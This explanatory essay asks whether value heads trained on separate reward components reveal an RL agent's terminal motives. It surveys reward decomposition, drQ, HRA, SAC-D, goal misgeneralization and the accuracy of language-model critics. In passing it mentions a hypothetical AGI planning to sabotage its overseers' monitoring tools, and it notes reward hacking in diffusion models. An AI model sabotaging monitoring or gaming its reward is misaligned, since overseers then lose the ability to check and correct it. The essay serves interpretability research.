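# Reading an agent's terminal motives from value heads trained on separate reward components

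## What would it mean to read an agent's motives from its value heads?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number computed by code the designer wrote, often as a sum of named parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) cites the video game Dota 2, where the reward adds up more than ten quantities such as kills, deaths and net worth. A designer who records the parts separately can train a network to predict each one through its own output, called a value head. Together these outputs look much like a list of the agent's motives, but whether they are one depends partly on how the designer split up the reward and partly on how the agent picks its actions.

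### The parts of an agent

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines the usual terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do. The agent receives a reward after each action, and its return is the sum of those rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. OpenAI's reasons for discounting are that cash now is better than cash later, and that an endless sum of rewards might otherwise have no finite value.

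A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s,a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whether or not π would have chosen it, and then follows π. The advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. All three quantities depend on π, so an action's Q-value is defined only relative to how the agent will behave afterwards.

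Some agents have no separate policy and instead compute a Q-value for every available action, then take the action with the highest value. Others use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and selects actions. The critic estimates values, which the training procedure uses to improve the actor. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and a "head" is a final output on top of layers it may share with other outputs. An ordinary critic has one head, which estimates the whole return. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to give the critic one head per reward component, train each head on its own component, and add the outputs to get the total used for the policy. In Lunar Lander, a standard test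 problem in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, the paper separates the reward into nine components, including a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller terms for staying upright and moving slowly.

### Why the heads add up

Write R_i for the i-th reward component and w_i for the weight the designer gives it. The total reward is then R(s,a) = Σ w_i R_i(s,a), with the sum running over the components. The component Q-value Q_i^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of component i alone, after action a and then policy π. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that these component Q-values add up, with the same weights, to the ordinary Q-value. The proof is short:

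1. By definition, Q^π(s,a) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t)], where E is the average over everything that might happen under π.
2. Put in the components: Q^π(s,a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)].
3. Change the order of the two sums: Q^π(s,a) = E[Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t,a_t)].
4. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other. This is the linearity of expectation, and it lets E move inside: Q^π(s,a) = Σ_i w_i E[Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t,a_t)].
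5. Each remaining average is a component Q-value, so Q^π(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i^π(s,a).

A delivery robot is at a junction. Its reward has a parcel component for deliveries, a safety component for keeping clear of pedestrians and a battery component for staying charged, each with weight 1. Its value heads predict the following.

| Route | Parcel | Safety | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 20 | 27 |
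| B | 2 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The robot takes route A. To illustrate the fourth step of the proof, suppose route A is clear half the time and blocked by roadworks the other half. The robot collects (10, 0, 20) when the route is clear and (2, 2, 20) when it is blocked. The totals are 30 and 24, which average 27. Averaging each component first gives (6, 1, 20), which also adds up to 27.

The identity holds only if every head predicts returns under the same policy. If the parcel head predicted returns for a robot that spends the rest of the day chasing parcels, and the safety head for one that spends it avoiding people, their sum would combine returns that no robot could get in the same day.

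The same point limits what anyone can learn by changing the weights. Doubling the weight on safety changes the totals to 28 for A and 30 for B, so B now scores higher. But both totals still assume that the robot follows its old policy after the junction, and a robot trained on the new weights would probably behave differently there. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a footballer's actions into components for shots, losing possession and having the ball in the attacking third, with weights set by judgement. The paper also reports results for other weights, and describes this as a sensitivity analysis of fixed predictions, which does not re-estimate the values for a new policy.

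### From one choice to a motive

Route A's value is 4 higher than route B's for parcels, 3 lower for safety and the same for the battery. A natural summary is that the agent "wants parcels more than safety." *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to endorsing this kind of summary, stating that once the reward consists of comprehensible types, people can understand an action just by checking which of those types it is aimed at.

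The method is useful for explaining a single choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to miss an obstacle. Separate Q-values for progress and for crashing can distinguish these two reasons, which a single Q-value cannot do.

The sentence about the robot goes further than this, though, and even the arithmetic doesn't support it. The weights are equal, so a unit of parcel reward counts as much as a unit of safety reward. The robot took the quicker route at this junction because the gain in parcel reward was larger than the loss in safety reward. At a junction where the quicker route offered 2 more for parcels and 3 less for safety, the same robot would take the safer route.

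Explaining a choice is also different from naming a motive. By a motive, people usually mean something that would show up in other situations too, and they distinguish motives by the reasons behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire intrinsic if a person wants its object at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. A person can want the same thing in both ways. The entry's example is a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. A related entry, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), applies the phrase "for its own sake" to what is good, which is a separate matter from what anyone pursues.

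For agents, the corresponding terms are terminal and instrumental motives. A terminal motive is something an agent pursues at least partly for its own sake, while an instrumental motive is something it pursues only because it leads to something else it pursues. If the robot presses lift buttons only when the lift takes it to a customer, pressing lift buttons is an instrumental motive. Keeping its battery charged could be instrumental, terminal or, as with the father, some of each.

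### Three things that pass for "what the agent wants"

When people say what an agent wants, they may mean the designer's reward term, the quantity a value head predicts, or what the policy keeps pursuing when circumstances change. In a well-behaved agent in familiar situations, all three coincide, so people switch between these meanings without noticing.

The reward term is a line of code that, for example, gives the agent a reward of 10 for each parcel delivered. It records what the designer decided to encourage.

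The head predicts how much of that reward will arrive. Philosophers often contrast beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, with desires, which people try to make the world fit. The prediction belongs with the beliefs, because training corrects it when the parcels fail to arrive. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise caution that value estimates represent an agent's beliefs and not ground truth. A head can predict a reward accurately without the agent wanting that reward.

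A policy's persistent goal is a pattern in its behaviour that becomes visible only when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Someone who had read only the reward code would have said that the agent wanted coins, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call the reward the agent was trained on its intended objective, and the reward it appears to optimise in the new setting its behavioural objective.

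Which of the three deserves the word "want" depends partly on one's theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this action-based theory, "want" best fits the policy. A minority view, which Timothy Schroeder developed from work by Fred Dretske, identifies desires with whatever drives reward-based learning. On that view, there is a strong case that the reward components are the agent's desires however the policy turns out, at least if the reward code counts as part of the agent. The definition of a terminal motive given above fits the action-based theory because it is about what an agent pursues. That theory seems the better choice for predicting what an agent will do next. The coin-game agent, for example, learned from rewards for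 coins alone, but knowing this is a poor guide to where it goes.

### Byrnes's proposal

The clearest statement of the case for reading heads as motives is Steven Byrnes's blog post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system as broadly capable as a person. Byrnes expects such a system to have a reward signal and a value function, as he thinks the human brain does, but he complains that the value function adds essentially nothing to anyone's understanding of the system. If an overseer discovers that the system is thinking about its own thought processes, it may be planning to sabotage the overseer's monitoring tools, or it may be improving its reasoning in a way the overseer would welcome. The value function gives a high number in either case. Byrnes also complains that a single number mixes up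 final goals and subgoals, because everything is just higher or lower value.

The robot example supports his point. Imagine a second robot whose heads give (1, 6, 20) for route A and (4, 2, 20) for route B. The totals are again 27 and 26, and it again takes A, but this time it does so because of the safety component, while the parcel component favors B. Nobody could tell the two robots apart at this junction from their totals.

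Byrnes assumes that the reward will be a sum of components that differ in ways meaningful to the programmer, such as a reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. Instead of adding these up first, the designer gives them to the system as a vector, with one entry per component. The system then learns a vector of values, one prediction per component, by the usual learning rule. It adds up the entries to compare two thoughts or actions, and policy learning still runs on the total, so in principle the system behaves exactly as it would with a single summed reward.

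With a separate value head for each reward component, Byrnes argues, an overseer who finds a highly valued thought can see "which of the reward components was the ultimate source of that value," however indirect the path from the thought to the reward. He also hopes that designers could later drop a component they had come to regret and see the system's valuations change at once. He expects the extra heads to add perhaps a few percent more computation, because twenty outputs are a small addition to a large network, and he thinks predictions might improve. He estimates that learning a separate policy for each component would take several times as much computation as learning one, with little gain in safety.

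MacGlashan and colleagues built something very similar a year later and found larger drawbacks. A straightforward many-headed version of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, did significantly worse than the original. They recovered the performance by changing how the algorithm handles its duplicate critics and, in their best version, by also adding a method for reconciling conflicts between the heads during training. On a simulated walking task, the original ran 174 training steps per second, while the repaired version ran 142 without that method and only 26 with it. The last figure is partly due to the software they used, and the networks were small, so it is a poor guide to the slowdown in a very large system. The claim that nothing changes is true of the sums on paper, but a network that has to learn many predictions at once may learn them worse, or occasionally better, than it would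 learn the total.

The claim about the ultimate source is partly right. Pressing a lift button gives the robot no reward, yet the parcel head may rate it at 5 because the lift leads to a customer. That 5 counts as parcel value however many doors and corridors lie in between. Separate heads can therefore trace a step's value back to the reward component it comes from, which a single value estimate can't do. But the trace ends at the reward components because the heads only divide value among those components. It would end there whether the robot pursued deliveries for their own sake, pursued something that usually comes along with deliveries, or acted out of habit. Inferring what the agent ultimately wants from the source of the value requires further premises.

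Byrnes's own goal is more modest. He labels the post as brainstorming and hopes only to make the reward-learning system less than totally useless for interpretability. He is also writing about an agent that uses its value function as it plans, which he argues a system would almost certainly have to do to come up with new and dangerous ideas. The value heads take part in each decision such an agent makes, whereas they play no part in the decisions of an actor that runs without its critic.

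### Five conditions

Suppose the robot's parcel head gives 6 for route A and 2 for route B. Someone reading motives from the heads would infer that parcel deliveries are one of the things the robot pursues for their own sake. Applying the same reasoning to all the heads, they would infer that the reward components are the full list of its terminal motives. These inferences depend on five conditions.

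1. Accuracy: each head correctly predicts what the agent's actual policy would collect of its component. This fails if the parcel head gives 6 where the robot's real behaviour would bring in 2, or if the head describes some other policy.
2. Division: the designer's choice of components is not arbitrary. This fails if a different set of components adds up to the same total reward, and so calls for the same behaviour, but yields a different list of motives.
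3. Use: the heads make a difference to what the policy does. This fails if the actor settles its choices in some other way, or if a head gives every option the same number, as the battery head does at the junction.
4. Coverage: the components include everything the policy pursues. This fails if the policy pursues something that no component records, such as the right-hand end of the level in the coin game.
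5. Finality: the policy pursues what the component rewards for its own sake. This fails if the robot looks after its battery only because a flat battery would put an end to its deliveries.

The identity Q(s,a) = Σ w_i Q_i(s,a) establishes none of them. It holds for every policy, even that of a robot that tosses a coin at each junction. That robot's heads for parcels, safety and battery could be perfectly accurate and sum exactly, although it pursues none of the three. The identity also gives no reason to prefer one set of components over another, so the designer is free to choose. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement learning agents, gives a language model the reward code used to train an agent and asks it to split the code into named components. The components are named after the reward function is written, and another model, or the same one on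 another day, might well propose different ones.

Weaker claims need fewer conditions. An engineer looking for faults needs hardly any of them, since finding a head that predicts badly is itself useful. Explaining why the robot took route A this morning requires accurate heads that the policy actually uses, and a division of the reward that the listener finds meaningful, but it doesn't matter much if the robot has other motives that played no part. Coverage and finality are needed for claims about the robot's ultimate aims, and so about what it would do in a city where the parcels, pedestrians and charging points are all in different places.

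## What does each value head predict, and how accurately?

A value head's accuracy, the first condition, depends partly on the rule that trains it. Two agents that learn from the same reward components and the same experience can end up with different heads because their training rules make different assumptions about what the agent will do next. A head can also be inaccurate under a sound rule if the network has learned poorly.

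### The next action

Value heads usually learn from one step of experience at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for component c and arrives in state s′. The training rule then moves the head's prediction, Q_c(s,a), a small way towards a target:

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

The target combines the reward already received, r_c, with the head's own estimate of future reward, which requires a next action, a′. If the head currently predicts 5, the target is 7, and the rule closes a tenth of the gap, the new prediction is 5.2. After many such updates, the head predicts the return of an agent that always chooses its next action the way the rule chooses a′, even if the real agent chooses differently.

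Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed building an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The agent learns the best policy for the total reward if the subagents update their Q-values with Sarsa, a standard rule that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. It learns a worse policy with Q-learning, in which each subagent uses the value of the next action that it rates highest itself.

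Simpkins and Isbell (2019) argue in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because no subagent controls what the whole agent does. In their test world, a rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf. Under Q-learning, the food values are calculated as if the rabbit only sought food, and the wolf values as if it only avoided the wolf, so adding the two biases its choices. Instead of adding the values, their method, Arbi-Q, learns which subagent should choose the action in each state. It did equally well whichever learning rule the subagents used, which supports the idea that adding the values causes the problem.

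Later methods use a single network with several heads, but they also require a choice of a′. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a′ for each head is the action with the highest value under that head. Decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ), by Juozapaitis and colleagues, sums the heads' values and uses the action with the highest total as a′ for every head. They also tested drSARSA, a version of Russell and Zimdars's approach in which a′ is the action the agent actually takes during learning. SAC-D, the multi-head version of soft actor-critic by MacGlashan and colleagues, draws a′ from the actor.

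Suppose the delivery robot has just earned 1 unit of parcel reward and no safety reward on its way to another junction. Going left there is worth 5 for parcels and 0 for safety. Going right is worth 1 for parcels and 6 for safety. The robot adds the two values for each direction and goes right, for a total of 7 instead of 5. With γ = 0.9 and the values at the new junction held fixed, the rules give the following targets for the step that brought the robot there.

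| How the rule picks a′ | Method | Parcel target | Safety target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action for that head alone | HRA | 5.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Best action for all heads together | drQ | 1.9 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Action taken during learning, on average, if 10% of choices are random | drSARSA | 2.08 | 5.13 | 7.21 |
| Action drawn from an actor that goes right 80% of the time, on average | SAC-D | 2.62 | 4.32 | 6.94 |

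The drQ row is correct if the robot always goes right from now on. The drSARSA row is correct if the robot sometimes goes left by accident, and the SAC-D row is correct if it goes left a fifth of the time. No robot could collect the rewards predicted in the HRA row, because it would have to go left for the parcels and right for safety at the same time.

### Heads that each have the agent to themselves

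If each head has learned its target perfectly, HRA's sum is never lower than Q*, the value of the best policy π* for the total reward. Each head's target, Q*_c, is the most that any policy could collect of component c, so it is at least Q_c^π*, the amount that π* collects. Adding up over the components gives Σ Q*_c ≥ Q*. The two sides are equal only if the same behaviour is best for every component at once.

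Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that HRA's summed values are generally not consistent, meaning that an agent that acts on them may not find the best policy for the total reward. They accepted this because they wanted faster learning. A head that predicts the reward from one piece of fruit needs to know only where the agent is and whether the fruit is there, so its value is much easier to learn than the value of a whole board of fruit. The approach also relies on the fact that very different values can lead to the same choices.

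In the fruit-collecting task, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to eat five fruits scattered over ten possible places, with one head per place. HRA learned faster than a single-value agent that used the same network. It did best with a variant target that averages over all possible next actions, as if the agent moved at random from then on. With this variant, the heads' predictions do add up exactly to a true total, because they all assume the same policy. But that policy is a random walk, while the agent using the heads moves efficiently toward the fruit. HRA also scored above human level at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. An agent can therefore perform very well with heads that wrongly predict what it will do.

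### Gold in Cliffworld

In other tasks the mismatch ruins the behaviour as well. Juozapaitis and colleagues built Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, some gold and two treasure chests. The better chest is worth 15 and the gold 10. Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the episode, and the best policy goes around the cliffs to the better chest. The agent had one head each for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure, and they trained it with neural-network versions of HRA, drQ and drSARSA.

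The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the better treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. The total Q-values alone would have shown only that it rated "right" above "up". The separate heads showed that it did so because the gold head predicted extra gold for every action except "up", which would have ended the episode. The treasure head's predictions were sensible.

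The experiment used γ = 0.99. Suppose the gold is ten moves away and gives a reward of 10 once. Bumping into the wall wastes one step, so the treasure is then worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. HRA's gold head predicts the return for an agent that goes to the gold after the bump, which is 10 × 0.99^10 = 9.04.

| Head | Up, into the treasure | Right, under HRA | Right, under drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 15 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
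| Gold | 0 | 9.04 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 23.89 | 14.85 |

HRA's total for "right" adds the return of an agent that takes the treasure next to the return of one that walks to the gold. The cliff head doesn't correct this, because it predicts the return of an agent that avoids cliffs. After the bump, the agent is in the same cell with the same values, so it bumps into the wall again. Even gold 400 moves away would have this effect, because the delay from a bump reduces the treasure's return by only 0.15.

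Under drQ, the best action overall in that cell is "up", so the gold head's target for "right" is 0.99 times the gold that follows from going up, which is zero. The value of "right" falls to 14.85, and the agent takes the treasure.

HRA's gold head accurately predicts what a gold-seeking agent could collect from that cell. The actual agent never goes to get any gold, so someone who read the heads as motives would wrongly conclude that it is after gold.

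### What drQ guarantees

Cliffworld is small enough to solve exactly, so Juozapaitis and colleagues used it to test the heads' accuracy. At each stage of training, they computed the true component Q-values for the agent's current policy and measured the average absolute difference between these and the heads' predictions. The difference fell to almost zero for drQ and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA.

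In principle, drSARSA has its own flaw. Its heads learn to predict rewards for an agent that makes some random moves to explore, but designers usually switch exploration off after training. For example, an agent that walks five steps along a cliff edge and makes one move in ten at random, choosing among four directions, has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each step, or about 12% over the whole walk. With a penalty of 10 for falling, the cliff head would predict about −1.2, but the correct value without exploration is 0 because the agent never falls. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because explaining a choice requires accurate values for the actions the agent rejected, and the agent learns those only by sometimes trying them. In Cliffworld, however, the measured error was tiny.

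drQ's advantage is that its heads learn about the policy without exploration even while the agent explores. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for every component, state and action, drQ's prediction converges with probability 1 to Q_c^π*(s,a), the component's true value under the best policy for the total reward. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink, with an infinite sum so that learning never stalls and a finite sum of squares so that random noise dies away.

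The usual proof for Q-learning shows that each update brings the values closer, on average, to a fixed point. That argument applies to drQ's total, but not at first to its components, because a′ keeps changing as the total changes. The drQ proof shows that it applies to the components after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough to settle which action is best in each state, a′ stops changing and each head just evaluates a fixed policy.

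The guarantee applies only to agents that store a separate number for every state and action, which neural networks don't do, and it holds only in the limit of endless training. Also, if two actions tie for the best total, there is more than one best policy, and the component values can depend on which one the agent follows. For example, if the robot has two equally good routes, one with more parcels and the other with more safety, the correct parcel value depends on which route it chooses.

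### Actors with many-headed critics

Actor-critic agents need a slightly different rule, because the actor chooses the actions. SAC-D trains on old steps of experience from memory, but for every head it sets a′ to the action the current actor would choose in s′. The heads therefore describe the current actor, even though an earlier version of it collected the data. Soft actor-critic also rewards the actor for varying its actions, which helps it explore. SAC-D treats this bonus as another component with its own head, so one head predicts a reward that comes from the training method and not from the task. In the published tests, the actor drew actions at random during learning but always used its average action when MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated it. As with drSARSA, the heads therefore describe a somewhat noisier agent than the one evaluated.

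Soft actor-critic trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower of their two predictions, because an actor trained to maximize predicted value tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. With many heads, SAC-D finds the copy with the lower total and uses all of its heads. Suppose one copy predicts 6 for parcels and 1 for safety, a total of 7, and the other predicts 3 and 5, a total of 8. SAC-D uses 6 and 1. The more obvious method, taking the lower prediction for each head separately, would give 3 and 1, a total of 4, which is far below either copy's estimate. Using all the heads from one copy avoids this excessively low total and keeps predictions from the same network together.

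The other repair deals with conflicts between heads that share most of a network. Each head's error has a gradient, which determines how training on that head changes the shared weights, and a change that improves the parcel head may make the safety head worse. With plain averaging, the head with the largest error dominates the update. MacGlashan and colleagues used an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which looks for a weighted mix of the gradients that most improves whichever head would improve least. In their runs, it gave low weight to heads with very large errors, which kept one badly wrong head from disrupting the others.

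They compared the versions of SAC-D with ordinary soft actor-critic in eight simulated environments: Lunar Lander, two versions of the walking robot Bipedal Walker, and five other tasks with simulated bodies. They scored ten trained policies per environment over ten episodes each. Overall, SAC-D scored well below soft actor-critic without the two repairs and slightly above it with both, though its scores varied more. On the harder version of Bipedal Walker, which adds obstacles, SAC-D with both repairs did much better than soft actor-critic.

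Dividing the reward into components can make prediction harder. In the Ant environment, where a four-legged robot must walk forward, SAC-D without CAGrad did worse than every other version. Even an untrained ant rarely fails badly enough to end an episode, so the critic saw few examples of endings. When an episode did end, the rewards for moving and staying healthy and the penalty for effort all stopped at once, and each head made a very large error. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic is less affected because the rewards and penalties partly cancel in the total. When they removed the endings, the gap between the two methods mostly closed.

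More recently, separate heads have been used in image generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, and it usually receives a reward only when the picture is finished. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained such a model on three rewards at once: one for matching the text prompt, one that predicts human preferences, and GenEval, which checks whether the picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. Their critic is a modified copy of the diffusion model with a small head for each reward. The rewards have different scales, and the researchers found that a single shared head made training slow.

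The final GenEval score was 0.499 with separate heads and 0.424 with one shared head. Separate heads also gave higher scores for human preference (0.344 against 0.314) and prompt matching (0.290 against 0.280). Training on several rewards also helped limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through unintended shortcuts. A model trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left out the background, and adding the human-preference reward restored richer scenes. Shortcuts still came to dominate if training went on long enough.

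Both this comparison and the SAC-D benchmark measure how well the trained model performs. The results are good evidence that separate heads are practical, but they are little evidence about whether each head is accurate, as HRA's success at Ms. Pac-Man illustrates.

### Errors in individual heads

To check a head, a tester lets the agent act, adds up the discounted rewards from that head's component, and compares the sum with the head's prediction. Ordinary runs cover only the actions the agent prefers. If the robot always takes route A, its daily work provides no evidence about the heads' predictions for route B, so a tester has to send it down B, let it carry on as usual from there, and count the parcels. Each head needs its own check because errors can cancel. For example, predictions of 8 for parcels and −1 for safety give the same total as the correct values of 6 and 1.

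Some errors can be spotted without a test. A head for a penalty should never predict a positive number, because the agent can at best avoid the penalty. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained HRA on Lunar Lander, they found very large positive predictions for penalties, including the one for high speed. They traced the errors to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training. The errors then grew because each head's training target includes its own later prediction. The researchers doubt anyone would have noticed the problem in a single combined value.

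SAC-D had a milder version of the same problem. Once the agent had learned to land, its predictions for the crash penalty drifted back and forth across zero. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by capping the crash target at zero and adding a training penalty for positive predictions. The predictions then stayed negative, but the change made no difference to how well the agent learned to land. This is a warning for anyone reading motives from value heads, because a positive crash value, taken literally, would suggest that the agent expected to gain from crashing, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the error.

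Another error came from what the agent could observe. In Lunar Lander, the heads' predictions mostly matched the rewards that followed, but the landing head's prediction went flat just after touchdown, when it should have been rising as the landing reward got closer. The simulator waits many steps after the spacecraft comes to rest before it gives the reward. The observations don't change during the wait, so the network receives the same input at every step and has to give the same output, however long it is trained.

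MacGlashan and colleagues added an observation that counts the time since the spacecraft stopped moving. They trained new landing predictors with and without it on 2,000 recorded flights, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The root-mean-square error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between prediction and actual return rose from 0.52 to 0.996. Without the extra observation, a reader might have taken the flat line to mean that the agent was no longer motivated to land, when it had already landed and was waiting.

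### Critics for language models

The most detailed recent measurements of critics come from language models. Researchers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, to train these models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a solution piece by piece and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The critic reads an unfinished solution and predicts the chance that it will end in a correct answer. Researchers can check this prediction by having the model finish the same solution many times and measuring how often the answer is correct.

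These critics normally have only one head. *T1* (2026) trains a language-model agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, and its critic is a second full-size copy of the model with a single value output. Other popular methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no critic and compare whole answers to the same question. The measurements still matter here because a critic with several heads would have to make the same kind of prediction with each head.

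*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO critics' predictions with the average outcome of 256 completions from each unfinished solution. Near the end of a solution, the critic's mean squared error was about 0.15, a typical miss of almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The ordinary critic was better at comparing solutions. Given one unfinished solution that went on to succeed and one that went on to fail, it gave the successful one a higher value in 78% of pairs. But within a solution, the step-to-step changes in its predictions had almost no correlation with the real changes in the chance of success, at least for the two kinds of reasoning step that made up about 90% of the sample.

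When the critic could see other attempts at the same problem, marked as right or wrong, its error fell to 0.05 and its success at comparing solutions rose to 94%. The correlation for individual steps reached only about 0.2.

Someone reading an agent's motives from a value head most needs it to capture how value changes from step to step. Adding a word to a text leads to exactly one new text, so when the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, the Q-value of writing a word equals the value of the text that includes it. A critic that misses the change between steps therefore can't be used to tell which choice was better. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics got the direction of change right. The ordinary PPO critic did so 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, about as often as chance. In one case, a solution's chance of success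 fell by 0.992 after a false claim, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Their remedy is a critic that makes its prediction by adding up a small contribution from each word. When both critics were trained on the same fixed model with the same loss function, the new one got the direction right 52.7% of the time and the old one 50.7%. When the model and critic trained together, the new critic's lead grew to between about 4 and 7 percentage points after the early stage. Models trained with it scored an average of 7.0 or 8.4 points higher on mathematics tests than those trained with ordinary PPO, depending on model size. A model can therefore improve a great deal with a critic that is only slightly better than chance at judging single steps.

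Why are these critics so insensitive? Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the problem value flattening and trace it partly to the training target. Every position in a solution gets the same target, the final result R. If the critic's predictions along a solution of length T are v_1 to v_T, with average v̄, then its mean squared error splits into two parts:

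(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions, so any change in the predictions within a solution adds to the error. If a solution fails, predicting 0.9 and then 0.1 gives an error of 0.41, while predicting 0.5 both times gives 0.25. The changing predictions have the larger error even if 0.9 and 0.1 were the true chances of success.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Averaged over enough solutions, the same squared error is smallest when every prediction equals the true chance of success, as Liang, Tang and colleagues confirm with a decomposition. A promising opening that ends in failure in one solution will end in success in others, and averaging over them corrects the critic's prediction. The problem is probably that a language model hardly ever writes the same long text twice, so the critic has to learn from texts that are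 only similar. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their words, and Li and colleagues found that they also push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. This makes it harder for the critic to learn a sharp difference between them. In FrozenLake, a simple maze game where the true values are known, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

Their fix was to train the critic on only three well-separated positions per solution, which reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. As training went on, the ordinary critic became better at distinguishing good solutions from bad ones, but its predictions within each solution became flatter. The usual measures of quality can miss this flattening. *T1*, for example, tracks explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for across a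 whole batch of text. A score pooled in this way can rise while the critic's predictions still don't show where a solution went wrong.

The experiments on flattening and on the direction of change used models with at most about 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. The formula, however, applies to any head whose component gives reward only at the end of an episode and whose training uses that final result, undiscounted, as the target at every step. If a delivery robot learned that way and received its parcel reward only on returning to the depot, its parcel head could accurately predict which days go well without showing which turns made the difference.

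## Which heads affect the agent's choices, and how can one tell?

A head can predict its reward accurately without affecting what the agent does. At the junction, the delivery robot's battery head predicts 20 for both routes, far more than any other head, but the robot would take route A with or without it. The condition called use concerns whether a head affects the agent's choices.

How a head can affect a choice depends on the kind of agent. A drQ agent always takes the action with the highest summed value, so the heads directly determine every choice. The actor in SAC-D learns from the slope of the summed heads, which shows how to change an action to raise the total. The actor can run without its critic after training, so measurements of the heads describe how they influenced the actor during training, not necessarily what it does now.

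### Comparing two actions

The simplest way to find out what each head contributes is to subtract. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), introduced the reward difference explanation (RDX), which lists how much more of each reward component the agent predicts from one action than from another. With the designer's weights included, the entry for component i when comparing actions a and b is

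Δ_i(s, a, b) = w_i Q_i(s, a) − w_i Q_i(s, b)

The entries add up to the difference between the two totals, so the agent prefers a to b exactly when that difference is positive. For the robot's routes A and B, the RDX is (4, −3, 0), which adds up to 1. Anything a head predicts equally for both actions cancels out. If the battery head predicted 2,000 for each route, the RDX would not change.

Erwig and colleagues tried the method on an agent that collects fruit on a grid where random lightning strikes can end the game. The reward had nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one position the agent preferred moving right to moving up. Four components counted against this choice, by 0.20 in total. The three largest advantages, all from fruit, added up to 0.22, so they were enough to explain the preference without counting any other advantages.

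A shortened list of this kind is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Juozapaitis and colleagues extended it to cover the reasons against an action as well as those for it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the disadvantage, d.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than d. Taking them from largest to smallest until the sum passes d will find it. This set is MSX+.
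3. Leave out the smallest member of MSX+ and add up the rest. The result, v, is too small to outweigh d.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v. This set, MSX−, shows why every reason in MSX+ was necessary.

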